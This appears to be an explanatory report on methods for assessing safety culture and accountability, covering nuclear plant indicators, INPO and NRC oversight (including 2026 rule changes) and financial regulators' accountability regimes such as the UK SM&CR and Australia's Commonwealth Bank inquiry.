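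Triangulation helps only if the methods are likely to go wrong in different ways. If the site's managers choose the interviewees, the documents and the meetings to observe, the three sources may agree because the managers selected them all. Triangulation also doesn't always produce an answer. Goncalves Filho and Waterson describe a study in which Stian Antonsen compared survey results with a qualitative account of the same Norwegian oil and gas platform and found them dramatically different. At least one must have been misleading or badly incomplete, but an assessor needs further evidence to decide which.

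Assessors can also disagree with one another. The simplest check is to have two of them judge the same material separately and count how often they agree, but this count is inflated when most of the material is unremarkable. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the assessors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two assessors read 100 interview notes and each marks 10 as showing a problem. They agree on 84 notes, but they would have agreed on about 82 if each had picked 10 at random, so kappa is .02/.18, or about .11. They marked only two of the same notes, and the rest of their agreement is on notes that neither marked.

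Teams often settle disagreements by discussion and report a joint conclusion. This probably improves the conclusion, but it hides how much they disagreed. Recording each person's judgement before the discussion would take little effort and preserve that information.

Some operators have a panel of their own managers do a smaller version of this work continuously. *A Management Approach for Assessing Nuclear Safety Culture Health Performance* (Warren and Gheorghe, 2016) describes one at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia. The panel reads entries in the corrective action programme, the plant's log of problems and their fixes, and sorts them under ten traits such as questioning attitude and decision-making. It gives special attention to entries that sound angry or frustrated, or that express doubt about whether managers can fix recurring problems.

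Warren and Gheorghe wanted to combine these counts with plant leaders' beliefs about what the counts imply for safety culture. Their method records the spread of judgements instead of averaging them. For example, a company that is excellent at short-term planning and poor at long-term planning is recorded as 50% excellent and 50% poor, rather than as "average". This is an improvement over conventional scoring, but the leaders are partly judging their own work. If they have grown used to a long list of unresolved complaints, the result will be falsely reassuring.

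### Operational records

Serious injuries are too rare at most sites to show much about culture. Washington River Protection Solutions, a contractor, looks after 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste at Hanford in Washington State. In the 21 months around its 2017 culture survey, it had about one injury every seven months that kept someone from their normal work. The company also tracked many things that happen more often. King and Hammond, with two colleagues, compared 29 such indicators with surveys from 2017 and 2020, as described in *Interpretive Guide to "Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance indicators"* (King and Hammond, 2023). The indicators included scores in emergency drills, visits by managers to worksites, and the number and age of unresolved problem reports.

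Higher survey scores coincided with better results on several indicators, particularly those about evaluating and resolving safety concerns. But the company had run the survey only twice, so almost any other change between 2017 and 2020 could explain the association.

How these indicators are defined matters a lot, even though they look more objective than survey answers. For example, a site might report the average age of its open corrective actions, which are fixes it has promised but not finished. If nine are 30 days old and one is 700 days old, the average is 97 days. If engineers then finish the nine newer ones, the average jumps to 700 days, although the site is in better shape. A count of serious actions past their deadline would be less misleading, as long as the site also reports how many deadlines it has extended.

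Overdue maintenance has a similar problem. The usual measure is the percentage of safety-critical tasks that are past their due date, and a manager can reduce it by approving later dates. Postponing a task may be justified, but an assessor needs to see the postponed tasks as well as the overdue ones.

Concerns that staff take outside the firm, to a regulator or a journalist, are harder still to interpret. A rise may mean that people no longer trust their managers, or only that the regulator has advertised its hotline. Having none may mean that managers handle concerns well, or that staff are afraid to report them. A more informative measure would be how many of these people first raised the matter internally, and what happened when they did. The Surry panel treats such allegations as a lower-yield source and considers them case by case. This is reasonable when cases are few and ambiguous,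 but it could lead the panel to discount people who had given up on internal channels.

#### Pairing leading and lagging indicators

The HSE's 2006 guide *Developing Process Safety Indicators* recommends choosing two indicators for each important risk control system, meaning each set of arrangements that controls a particular hazard. The site first states what the system should achieve and picks a lagging indicator that would show a failure to achieve it. The site then identifies the activities the system most depends on and picks a leading indicator of whether people carry them out properly.

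For example, a chemical site that unloads tankers through flexible hoses aims to prevent hose leaks. The lagging indicator could be the number of leaks, and the leading indicator could be the percentage of hose inspections that staff complete on time.

The two indicators are most useful when they disagree, which a manager who looks at only one of them would miss. If staff complete 98% of inspections on time and hoses still leak, the inspections may be careless, too infrequent or aimed at the wrong fault. If staff complete only 60% and nothing leaks, the site may be inspecting more often than it needs to, or may have been lucky.

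The paired indicators cover only the controls that staff at a site thought to list, and they measure process safety much more than culture. A high inspection rate shows that people do the inspections, but not whether an inspector who found a faulty hose would feel able to stop the delivery.

#### The four tiers of API RP 754

The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, first published in 2010, sorts process-safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers. The top two tiers count releases of material from the equipment meant to contain it.

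| Tier | What the site counts | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes with major consequences, such as a death, a costly fire or a large release | Public reporting and comparison between companies |
| 2 | Escapes with lesser consequences, such as a smaller release or a less serious injury | Public reporting and comparison between companies |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a process exceeding its safe limits or a relief valve opening | Learning within the site |
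| 4 | How well people run the safety arrangements, such as overdue inspections or unfinished training | Learning within the site |

Companies convert the counts in the top two tiers into rates:

rate = number of events × 200,000 / hours worked

One hundred full-time employees work roughly 200,000 hours a year. A site with two Tier 1 events in four million hours has a rate of 0.1 per 200,000 hours. Hours worked are a convenient denominator, but the danger of a refinery depends more on its equipment and materials than on the size of its workforce. If two identical refineries had the same number of escapes, the one with twice as many staff would have half the rate.

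Tier 1 events are also rare. If a refinery averages one every five years, and the events are independent, it has about a 37% chance of having none in a given five years. A refinery with twice the risk still has about a 14% chance, so a clean record is weak evidence of low risk. Tier 3 and Tier 4 events are frequent enough to track monthly, but sites define them differently. Tier 4 reflects culture most closely, but its definitions vary the most, which makes it the least suitable tier for comparing firms.

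### Data that nobody produced for the assessor

People may behave differently when they know someone is assessing their culture. Unobtrusive indicators avoid this by using material that already exists for another purpose, such as employees' online reviews of their employer. *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) reviews research up to the end of 2017 and identifies 35 articles with 135 indicators from 16 kinds of source. Annual reports were the most common source, followed by industry data, online reviews, company policies and data about executives. Two-thirds of the indicators concerned the values of managers rather than the whole workforce.

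Researchers score text mainly by counting words. To measure how much a company cares about integrity, for example, they might count how often its annual report uses words from a list about honesty and ethics. They might also infer what a company's managers value from its practices, such as whether it has a certain policy or how it rewards its executives.

Reader and colleagues first judged whether each indicator reflected a group's shared values. Eighty-one of the 135 did. Many of the others had causes besides culture. A lawsuit, for instance, may reflect the values of the person suing. For those 81, the reviewers then looked for evidence of sound measurement and of an association with an independent outcome. Twelve indicators had both kinds of evidence, 52 had one, and 17 had neither.

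The best results came from large collections of text. In one study of more than 400,000 employee reviews, language about goals was associated with higher future earnings. In another, of 1.8 million reviews, language about results was associated with a firm's value rising in the short term and falling in the long term.

These are financial outcomes, though, and the 12 best-supported indicators concerned results, customers, and how far colleagues collaborate and support one another. None measured integrity, which is probably the closest of the review's categories to what a safety regulator wants to know about. Integrity had the most indicators, 38, but only 16 passed even the first test. The method looks promising for culture in general, but the review contains little evidence that it works for safety.

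Reader and colleagues point out that a word count can't distinguish an employee who writes "ethics" to praise a company from one who writes it to accuse the company of fraud. Analysing the "pros" and "cons" sections of reviews separately helps, as does software that estimates whether the surrounding words are positive. The sources can also be biased, because companies write annual reports to impress investors and people with a grievance may be more likely to post reviews.

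Reader and colleagues suggest complaints and regulators' audits as future sources of indicators. Staff turnover and board minutes are other possible sources. High turnover may reflect fear or better pay at a nearby employer, so it would be more useful to know whether people who raise concerns leave sooner than colleagues in the same jobs. Board minutes could show whether directors ever questioned an executive about safety, which is the kind of accountability Bovens describes. But whoever writes the minutes may be cautious because they expect lawyers to read them, and will have more reason to be cautious once a regulator uses the minutes as an indicator.

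Reader and colleagues see these data as a supplement to surveys, and suggest that regulators could use them cheaply to pick out organisations for a closer look. Limiting the data to this use is sensible, because a false alarm would lead to a visit rather than a penalty. However, employees who post reviews or send emails have rarely agreed to take part in such research, and Reader and colleagues warn against breaching their anonymity.

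### When the number of reports doubles

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The number of reported near misses can rise because more of them happen or because staff report a larger share. Suppose staff at a plant reported 40 of 100 near misses last year and 80 near misses this year. There could have been 200 near misses this year, with 40% reported again, or 100, with 80% reported.

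Other records can help an assessor distinguish an increase in hazards from an increase in candour. The invented figures below show what the assessor might expect to see in each case.

| | Last year | This year, if staff are more candid | This year, if there are more hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Serious events among them | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Anonymous reports | 20 | 16 | 40 |
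| Typical days to closure | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Events that inspectors found | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Of those, events that staff had also reported | 8 | 16 | 16 |

When incident reports double from one year to the next, their severity is a good first check on whether staff have become more candid or the plant more dangerous. Serious events are usually harder to hide, so staff were probably already reporting most of them, and greater candour should mainly add minor ones. If serious reports double too, the plant may well have become more dangerous. Someone other than the reporter should grade severity by what could have happened, using the same rules in both years.

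The share of reports made anonymously can indicate how much staff trust their managers. In the candid case, it falls from 50% to 20% because more people are willing to sign their names. A rise could mean that staff trust their managers less, even if they are reporting more. A new anonymous hotline would also raise the share, so the assessor needs to know whether the reporting channels have changed.

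Time to closure is weaker evidence about why reports rose. More hazards mean more repairs and longer delays, but a plant with spare engineers could keep up whether or not hazards had increased. Time to closure may better predict whether people keep reporting, since those who wait months for a fix have little reason to report again.

Independent detection is the most informative of the four because it gives an estimate of how much staff leave out. If inspectors look for near misses without using the staff reports, the share of their finds that staff had also reported is an estimate of the share of all near misses that staff report. The estimated total is then

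total = staff reports × inspectors' finds / events that both found

Last year's estimated total is 40 × 20 / 8 = 100. This year's is 80 × 20 / 16 = 100 in the candid case and 80 × 40 / 16 = 200 in the hazardous one. These estimates are rough. With only 20 finds last year, the true total could plausibly have been anywhere from about 65 to 210. The estimates will be too low if inspectors and staff tend to notice the same conspicuous events.

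The Hanford contractor's records allow a partial comparison of this kind. Between the period around its first survey and the period leading up to its second, its own people went from identifying about 188 problems a month to 198, while outsiders went from identifying 24 to 16. Regulatory inspections fell only from 2.5 to 2.2 a month, so fewer visits probably don't explain the whole drop. The average age of reports awaiting evaluation also fell, from 38 to 23 days. These changes are consistent with the workforce getting better at finding its own problems, but outsiders may also have looked less hard, and the monthly totals don't separate serious problems from trivial ones.

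## How do nuclear regulators and the industry's own body judge culture?

Two outside bodies judge the safety culture of American nuclear plants. INPO, the utilities' own body, sends experts to every plant and keeps its ratings confidential. The NRC publishes its conclusions about culture, which it bases mainly on its inspectors' findings. Unlike INPO, it can also order a plant to shut down. This arrangement is probably the most developed case of self-regulation backed by a state regulator.

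### INPO's visits and rankings

The utilities set up INPO in 1979, before the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had published its final report. Mary Jo Rogers, a consultant who used to work for the nuclear operator Exelon, describes INPO's methods in Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks at a site, watching how it works and reviewing its data. The team reports on strengths and areas for improvement, and the site's leaders say in writing what they will do about the problems.

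Visitors from other plants know the work well enough to recognise a shortcut, and they can take good ideas home. They also know that their own plant will be reviewed in turn, which might make them either more careful or more lenient.

INPO also holds a yearly conference for the utilities' chief executives and senior nuclear managers. In a closed session, the chief executives see a ranking of the plants from best to worst. This comes close to Bovens's accountability mechanism, since an executive whose plant ranks near the bottom must face a forum of people who understand the business and know the result. But the ranking, like the British survey's quartiles, shows only how plants compare with one another.

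The utilities' mutual insurer reportedly considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. If so, a poor rating costs a utility money even if the public never hears of it, which gives managers another reason to impress INPO's evaluators.

Nuclear companies also cooperate outside the formal visits. In 2006 the River Bend plant in Louisiana had trouble managing the nuclear reaction in its core and had to reduce power or shut down several times. One of its operators contacted an Exelon manager he had met on an industry committee. Exelon competes with River Bend's owner, Entergy, but the manager spent a week at the plant with his superiors' full support.

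### Why competitors police one another

The usual explanation comes from Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Nuclear executives believed that a disaster at any plant would seriously harm the whole industry, so each had a stake in how well the others ran their reactors.

An example with made-up numbers shows how large a utility's stake in the safety of other plants could be. Suppose 60 utilities each run one plant, and each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year. For any one utility, the chance of an accident at one of the other 59 plants is about 59 in 10,000. Suppose also that an accident elsewhere would cost the utility a tenth as much as its own, through new regulations, forced shutdowns and public opposition. Its expected loss from the other plants is then nearly six times that from its own. It should be willing to pay for inspections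 of the other plants, and to accept inspections of its own in return.

Using the same numbers, an accident would cost the plant's owner 1 unit and the other 59 utilities 5.9 units in total. The owner bears only about a seventh of the industry's loss, so it will spend too little on safety if it considers only its own share. The utilities therefore can't simply trust one another to be careful, but an industry body can correct for this by making each utility answer to the others.

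However, these calculations leave out the people who live near the plant. The industry has a financial reason to prevent harm to them only to the extent that the harm also costs the industry money, which is a good argument for keeping a state regulator as well. Publicity about a badly run plant could hurt every utility, which gives utilities a reason to fix weak plants but also a reason to keep quiet about them.

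### The ten traits

INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) divides a good culture into ten traits. INPO defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that puts safety ahead of competing priorities.

| Category | Traits |
|---|---|
| What individuals contribute | Questioning attitude; personal accountability; safety communication |
| What managers contribute | Decision-making; leadership accountability; a respectful work environment |
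| The systems managers run | Work processes; continuous learning; an environment for raising concerns; problem identification and resolution |

Each trait has several attributes that say more specifically what an assessor should look for. Personal accountability means that everyone takes personal responsibility for safety, and that responsibility and authority are well defined and clearly understood. It has three attributes:

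- **Standards:** people understand why they must follow nuclear standards, and all levels of the organisation exercise accountability when someone falls short.
- **Job ownership:** people understand and show personal responsibility for the behaviour and work practices that support nuclear safety.
- **Teamwork:** people and groups communicate and coordinate, within and across organisational boundaries, so that the plant stays safe.

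Most of this is what Bovens calls accountability as a virtue. Only the second half of the "standards" attribute comes close to accountability as a mechanism, and it doesn't specify who may question whom. Other traits contain parts of a mechanism. Under decision-making, a single person should be accountable for each nuclear safety decision. Under safety communication, leaders should explain the basis for their decisions promptly. A questioning attitude includes offering opposing views, and leadership accountability includes aligning rewards and sanctions with safety.

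To judge whether a plant holds people to account, an assessor should probably combine these four attributes instead of relying on the trait with "personal accountability" in its name. For example, the assessor could pick a recent decision to postpone a repair and check who made it, what reasons they gave, whether anyone challenged them, and whether the decision affected their appraisal.

INPO wrote the 2012 list partly because plant staff had to work with two sets of terms. INPO's earlier document used "principles" and "attributes", while the NRC used "components" and "aspects", and staff were unsure what the essential elements of a healthy culture were. INPO and industry staff developed the new list with input from regulators and the public, and provided a table matching its terms to the older ones. The NRC published its own version of the common language.

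A shared vocabulary lets a plant's managers compare an inspector's criticism with their own records. It also makes INPO and the NRC less independent as checks on each other, because both may miss a problem the vocabulary doesn't cover.

### From a finding to a judgement about culture

The NRC has inspected for symptoms of poor culture since it introduced its current oversight system in 2000. It expanded this work after workers discovered severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. In 2004 its Commissioners told staff to use inspectors' observations and other information the NRC already had, and not to survey plant employees.

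Morrow and colleagues describe the procedure used in 2010–11. For example, if an inspector discovered that a worker had carried out maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector recorded a finding, which is a documented deficiency in the plant's performance. If the inspector thought the lapse came mainly from weak control of work across the plant, the finding also received a "cross-cutting aspect" that named this cause. Each aspect belonged to one of three areas: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and whether staff felt free to raise concerns.

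The NRC reviewed the aspects twice a year. In the first two areas, four or more findings with the same aspect within 12 months counted as a "theme". If the NRC then had doubts about the scope of the plant's response or its progress, it declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue".

The second step, asking whether managers had noticed the pattern and were dealing with it, was a sensible way to separate poor culture from bad luck, because themes can arise by chance. If a plant averages 24 findings a year and they fall at random across the 23 aspects in use in 2025, the chance that at least one aspect gets four or more findings is about 40%. For a plant that averages 12, it is about 5%. So a theme partly reflects how many findings a plant has, which depends on how hard the inspectors look.

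### What applies in 2026

The rule of four no longer applies. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual chapter issued on 14 May 2026, sets out the current procedure. An NRC index (2026) still listed the chapter as current in late August.

| Step | 2010–11 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a finding | A specific aspect, such as control of work | One of the three broad areas |
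| Theme in human performance | 4 findings with the same aspect in 12 months | 20 findings in the whole area in 12 months |
| Theme in problem identification and resolution | 4 findings with the same aspect in 12 months | 12 findings in the whole area in 12 months |
| What turns a theme into an issue | NRC doubts about the plant's response | The same theme in three consecutive assessments |

The assessments still take place every six months and each covers 12 months, so they overlap. An issue in either of these areas can open no earlier than a year after the theme first appears. The NRC's opinion of the plant's response now matters more for closing an issue than for opening one. A regional office can close an issue if it has confidence in the plant's efforts, even if there are still enough findings for a theme.

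A theme requires less evidence when it concerns fear of speaking up. One finding in an 18-month period is enough if the problem affects more than one person. A serious enforcement action over discrimination is also enough, as is a "chilling effect letter", in which the NRC warns a plant that its staff may be afraid to raise concerns. But the NRC waits for a fourth consecutive assessment before it opens an issue, because such problems take time to correct. Even then, it may not open one if the plant has made enough progress.

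NRC staff argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that replacing 23 possible labels with three would make the labels less subjective and save inspectors and operators time. The Commissioners acted on the proposals on 27 January 2026, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026).

Inspectors will probably agree more often when they have only three labels to choose from, but the labels will be less informative. A plant with 12 human-performance findings in a year, five of them with the same aspect, would have had a theme in 2010 but doesn't have one now. A plant with 20 unrelated lapses has a theme now, although it might not have had one under the old rule. The second plant may well be badly run, but its managers learn little from the theme about what to fix.

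The NRC has also approved a cut of about 38% in the resources for safety inspections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary. If findings fell in proportion, a plant that would have had 20 would have about 12, and would lose its theme without any change in its culture. The fall may be smaller if the NRC drops the least productive inspections first. New screening thresholds, described in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), may also change how many problems count as findings. Comparing the number of themes before and after 2026 will therefore be a poor way to judge whether culture has improved.

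### How far oversight can rise

The NRC grades each plant's inspection findings and performance indicators Green (very low significance), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). These grades determine the plant's column in the NRC's "Action Matrix", and so how strictly the plant is overseen. A cross-cutting issue doesn't by itself move a plant into a stricter column.

| Column | What puts a plant there in 2026 | How the NRC deals with culture |
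|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | Inspectors review the operator's analysis of causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | The operator must consider whether culture contributed; the NRC may request an independent assessment if the operator missed a problem |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | The NRC evaluates the operator's assessment and carries out its own |
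| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

Inspectors follow up on a cross-cutting issue whichever column the plant is in. If the issue appears in a second consecutive letter, the regional office may ask for a written response, a meeting or an assessment of the plant's safety culture. If the issue still persists, senior NRC officials may meet the company's board of directors. This is one of the few steps in the procedure that involve the top of the company, and it gives directors a reason to question their executives.

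The more intensive methods apply only to plants that are already in trouble. For the NRC's *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023), agency staff examined data from 2007 to 2021. They judged the culture assessments in Column 4 highly effective at finding what had contributed to a plant's decline. They found that inspectors could identify plants with possible weaknesses in Columns 1 and 2, but that the programme sometimes failed to get the operator to act before performance got worse, which is part of its purpose.

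Very few plants reach the later columns. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The methods the review team rated most highly therefore applied to none of the 95.

The NRC has also made Column 3 harder to reach. Originally, two White findings in the same area of performance could put a plant there. The threshold rose to three in 2015, and since 2026 no number of White findings is enough. The review team thought the 2015 change had left a gap, because culture problems had since arisen at Column 2 plants that might have received a closer review under the original rule. Some staff and managers disagreed, and thought culture reviews should follow the same threshold as other serious measures. The latest change may make little practical difference, because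 the staff noted in 2025 that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating White findings since 2015. The review team's concern is still unresolved, because it was about plants that stay in Column 2.

### Why there is a policy statement and no binding rule

The NRC's 2011 policy statement on safety culture defines it as the core values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff jointly commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals. The statement sets out what the agency expects, but inspectors can't cite a plant for violating it.

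The Commissioners had already rejected a regulation on culture and a routine inspection procedure for it in 2004. They wanted inspectors to rely on more objective findings. There are good reasons for this choice. A rule has to define a violation, and nobody has established a threshold between a healthy and an unhealthy culture. A plant could also comply by writing a culture programme and filing training records, without anyone behaving differently. If the regulator prescribed how managers should lead, it would be harder to hold them responsible for the result.

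Even without a general rule, the NRC can act against related violations, such as retaliation against workers, and impose binding conditions on that plant. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives several examples. In 1998 the NRC determined that a supervisor at the South Texas Project had retaliated against four workers for raising safety concerns. It ordered the owner to assess the plant's safety culture periodically and to consider employees' views in supervisors' annual appraisals. Because the order required specific actions, inspectors could check compliance.

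But orders of this kind usually come after someone has been harmed. The 2023 review team concluded that the cross-cutting programme had not fully met its objectives. One of its options was to assess culture at every plant every two or three years, which it estimated would take 60 to 80 inspection hours each time. Senior regional staff suggested a less time-consuming option: NRC managers would discuss any culture concerns with the operator after the existing quarterly reviews. In October 2024 the NRC added guidance on culture concerns to those reviews.

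### Confidential ratings and public letters

The NRC's letters about cross-cutting issues are public, so a local newspaper can report that a plant has such an issue. INPO shares its rankings only within the industry.

The argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely. A shift supervisor is more likely to tell a visiting engineer which alarms her crew has learned to ignore if she doesn't expect to read about it in the press. A utility is more likely to give INPO its unflattering internal reports if opponents of the plant can't use them in court. However, the supervisor's chief executive still sees the ranking, so whether she speaks freely probably depends more on how her managers treat bad news than on confidentiality.

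The argument against keeping the ratings confidential is that nobody outside the industry can check INPO's work. INPO makes utilities accountable to one another but not to the public. People who live near the lowest-ranked plant don't know its rank, and independent researchers can't readily test whether the ratings predict later trouble or notice if INPO becomes too lenient.

The regulator can see some safety-culture assessments that the public can't. In a 2009 draft guideline, *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed that each site assess its own culture every two years, with INPO evaluating it in the alternate years. NRC staff could read both reports at the site, which presumably keeps copies out of the agency's files, where the public might be able to request them.

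The draft also proposed that the NRC stop declaring substantive cross-cutting issues, on the grounds that the industry's process gave a broader picture. It may well have done so, since it drew on audits, staff concerns and performance trends as well as inspections. But the public would have lost one of the few culture judgements it could see. The NRC kept its own process, although it has since changed the rules.

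Confidentiality seems easier to justify for interview notes than for overall ratings, particularly old ones. INPO could release ratings from ten years ago with the plants' names removed, and researchers could test them against what happened later. INPO and the NRC have already combined data without revealing names, in the 2010 survey.

### The regulator's own culture

NRC inspectors also must be able to report problems without fear. An inspector who expects trouble for an unwelcome finding may not write it up, and the plant's record will then look better than it should.

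Dave Lochbaum wrote the 2017 report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. He argued that the agency failed the standard it applied to plants. In staff surveys, 8% of NRC employees in 2010 and 13% in 2015 said they could not disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal. The agency has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with its positions, but in both 2009 and 2012 only 15% said they would be willing to use it. Lochbaum compared such results with surveys at plants where the NRC had intervened. At Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey, for example, 6% of workers said they could not take concerns to the plant's employee concerns programme without fear of retaliation.

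The comparison is weaker than it looks because the surveys asked different questions and the NRC had other reasons to intervene at Salem and Hope Creek, where managers had kept reactors running with safety equipment they knew was broken. The figures are also about a decade old. Still, the rise from 8% to 13% doesn't depend on any comparison with plants, and Lochbaum is right that a regulator would take a similar trend at a plant seriously.

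The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* quotes an internal NRC report on a focus group held in the agency's Texas regional office after a 2009 staff survey. The group discussed the agency's open-door policy, which let staff take a problem to a more senior manager. Several participants had gone to a manager about their immediate supervisor. In every case they described, someone told the supervisor about the meeting, and the supervisor promptly confronted the employee.

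## How do financial regulators assess accountability and risk culture?

Bank regulators pay close attention to incentives when they assess risk culture, their term for shared norms about taking, reporting and challenging risk. They do so because harmful decisions at a bank often make money for the bank and for the person who makes them, at least for a few years. For example, an adviser may sell a customer insurance that will never pay out, or a manager may put off fixing the software that reports suspicious cash deposits. A nuclear reactor operator, by contrast, seldom gains financially from skipping a check.

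Regulators have also tried to assess accountability directly. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or by pointing to committee decisions that no individual had to explain.

### Naming the person who must answer

Britain's response was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

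A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start the job. The firm writes a statement of responsibilities for each one and a responsibilities map showing how it divides up its work and who reports to whom. A supervisor can compare the two to look for activities that nobody is in charge of, or where two people could each blame the other if something went wrong. Below the senior managers, the firm itself must certify every year that staff in jobs that could cause significant harm are fit to do them.

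The regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the part of the business involved at the time, and the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. In 2023, for example, the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over the bank's botched move to a new computer system. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly.

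This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the manager must explain their actions to a regulator who can impose consequences. The test also resembles just culture, since a manager who acted sensibly can escape a penalty even if the outcome was terrible. But a complete map doesn't show whether anyone in the firm challenges the named person before a regulator does.

Australia introduced similar rules for its large banks in July 2018. Each bank had to register its accountable executives and keep a map showing who was responsible for which key risks. The regulator could disqualify executives who failed to meet their obligations. A broader Financial Accountability Regime replaced these rules for banks in 2024 and extended to insurers and pension funds in 2025.

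The main objection to holding named managers responsible is that it encourages paperwork and defensive decisions. A manager who may have to prove years later that she took reasonable steps has good reason to record every warning and get a lawyer's approval before each decision. Some of this is useful scrutiny, but some protects only the manager. She may also turn down sensible business, because a regulator is unlikely to investigate her for a product the firm never sold.

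In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. However, they were answering their own supervisor, and their opinion doesn't show how large the improvement was. The industry's response to proposals for reform is perhaps better evidence, because firms could have asked for much weaker rules. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), support for streamlining the regime without undermining its benefits was widespread. Neither source measures whether managers have become more defensive. A researcher could test that by comparing how long firms took to make similar decisions before and after the regime applied to them.

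The government and the regulators have accepted part of the complaint. They want to cut the regime's overall burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability robust, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The regulators published a first phase of changes on 22 April 2026. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to the rules on statements of responsibilities, responsibilities maps and certification, among others. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reported that most changes took effect on 24 April and those to regulatory reporting on 10 July. A more extensive second phase depends on legislation, and in April the FCA expected to consult on it later in the year.

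HM Treasury also wants to cut the regulators' deadline for deciding on senior managers' applications from three months to two (*Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). This may make little difference, because the FCA already decided 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA 98%, according to the FCA's latest quarterly figures (2026).

Regulators can count forms and hours to find out whether the burden has fallen by the target of 50%. It is much less clear how they would notice if accountability had weakened too.

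### Watching boards and asking staff

The Dutch central bank observes how executives behave. For more than a decade, it has employed organisational psychologists who work alongside its ordinary supervisors. They read minutes, interview directors and staff, use questionnaires, and sit in on board meetings. They want to know who speaks first, whether anyone contradicts the chief executive, and what happens to anyone who does. They then discuss with the board the patterns they have seen.

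Suppose a bank's minutes record unanimous approval of a takeover. An observer in the room might see the chief executive give his opinion first, and a director start to object and then let the matter drop. A responsibilities map would not show this, and a staff survey probably wouldn't either, because few employees attend board meetings.

The Dutch supervisors' method is close to the one Schein recommended and is similarly expensive. Directors may also behave better while a psychologist is watching. Like INPO's ratings, the supervisors' conclusions about individual banks are confidential, so outsiders can't easily test them against what happened later.

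Surveys are cheaper and cover more people. The Banking Standards Board, which British banks funded and joined voluntarily, surveyed its members' staff every year from 2016. It asked about nine qualities, including honesty, openness and accountability. Each member could compare its results with its peers', but the public saw results only for the industry as a whole. The board was not a regulator and couldn't penalise anyone. This may have made staff and managers more candid, but it also meant a bank could ignore poor results. The board later became the Financial Services Culture Board and has since closed.

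Australia has combined surveys, self-assessment and inquiry, and its investigation of Commonwealth Bank shows in unusual detail what each method can find.

### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, took Commonwealth Bank to court over breaches of anti-money-laundering laws. The bank had already had a string of scandals. Its insurance arm, for instance, had sold policies with an outdated definition of a heart attack. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, appointed three people to find out why the scandals kept happening. One of them, John Laker, had overseen the bank's supervision himself as APRA's chair until 2014.

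For the *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), the panel and its staff conducted more than 90 interviews, reviewed over 10,000 documents and held 11 focus groups with about 110 randomly chosen middle managers. They also sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 bank staff and received about 6,000 replies.

Two of the survey's questions show how much the results depend on wording. More than 90% of respondents agreed that their performance objectives encouraged them to manage risk effectively, but only about half agreed that the bank penalised people who took unacceptable risks, even if those risks led to a sale or saved money. Asking only the first question, which covers what the bank had written down, would have made the bank look excellent while missing what happens when safety and profit conflict.

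#### Who owned the risks

The panel distinguished responsibility for one's own actions from accountability for whatever happens within one's area of control. It found many risks that nobody was accountable for in this sense.

For example, in 2006 the bank introduced a system to record the collateral for its loans, such as mortgages. Many divisions used it, but none was in charge of it. In 2014 APRA recommended an audit, and the auditors reported that the bank had never identified a business owner for the system. In 2015, managers were still arguing about who should own it. The executive committee then took up the dispute, and the chief executive nominated two managers as jointly accountable. After that, the bank upgraded the system.

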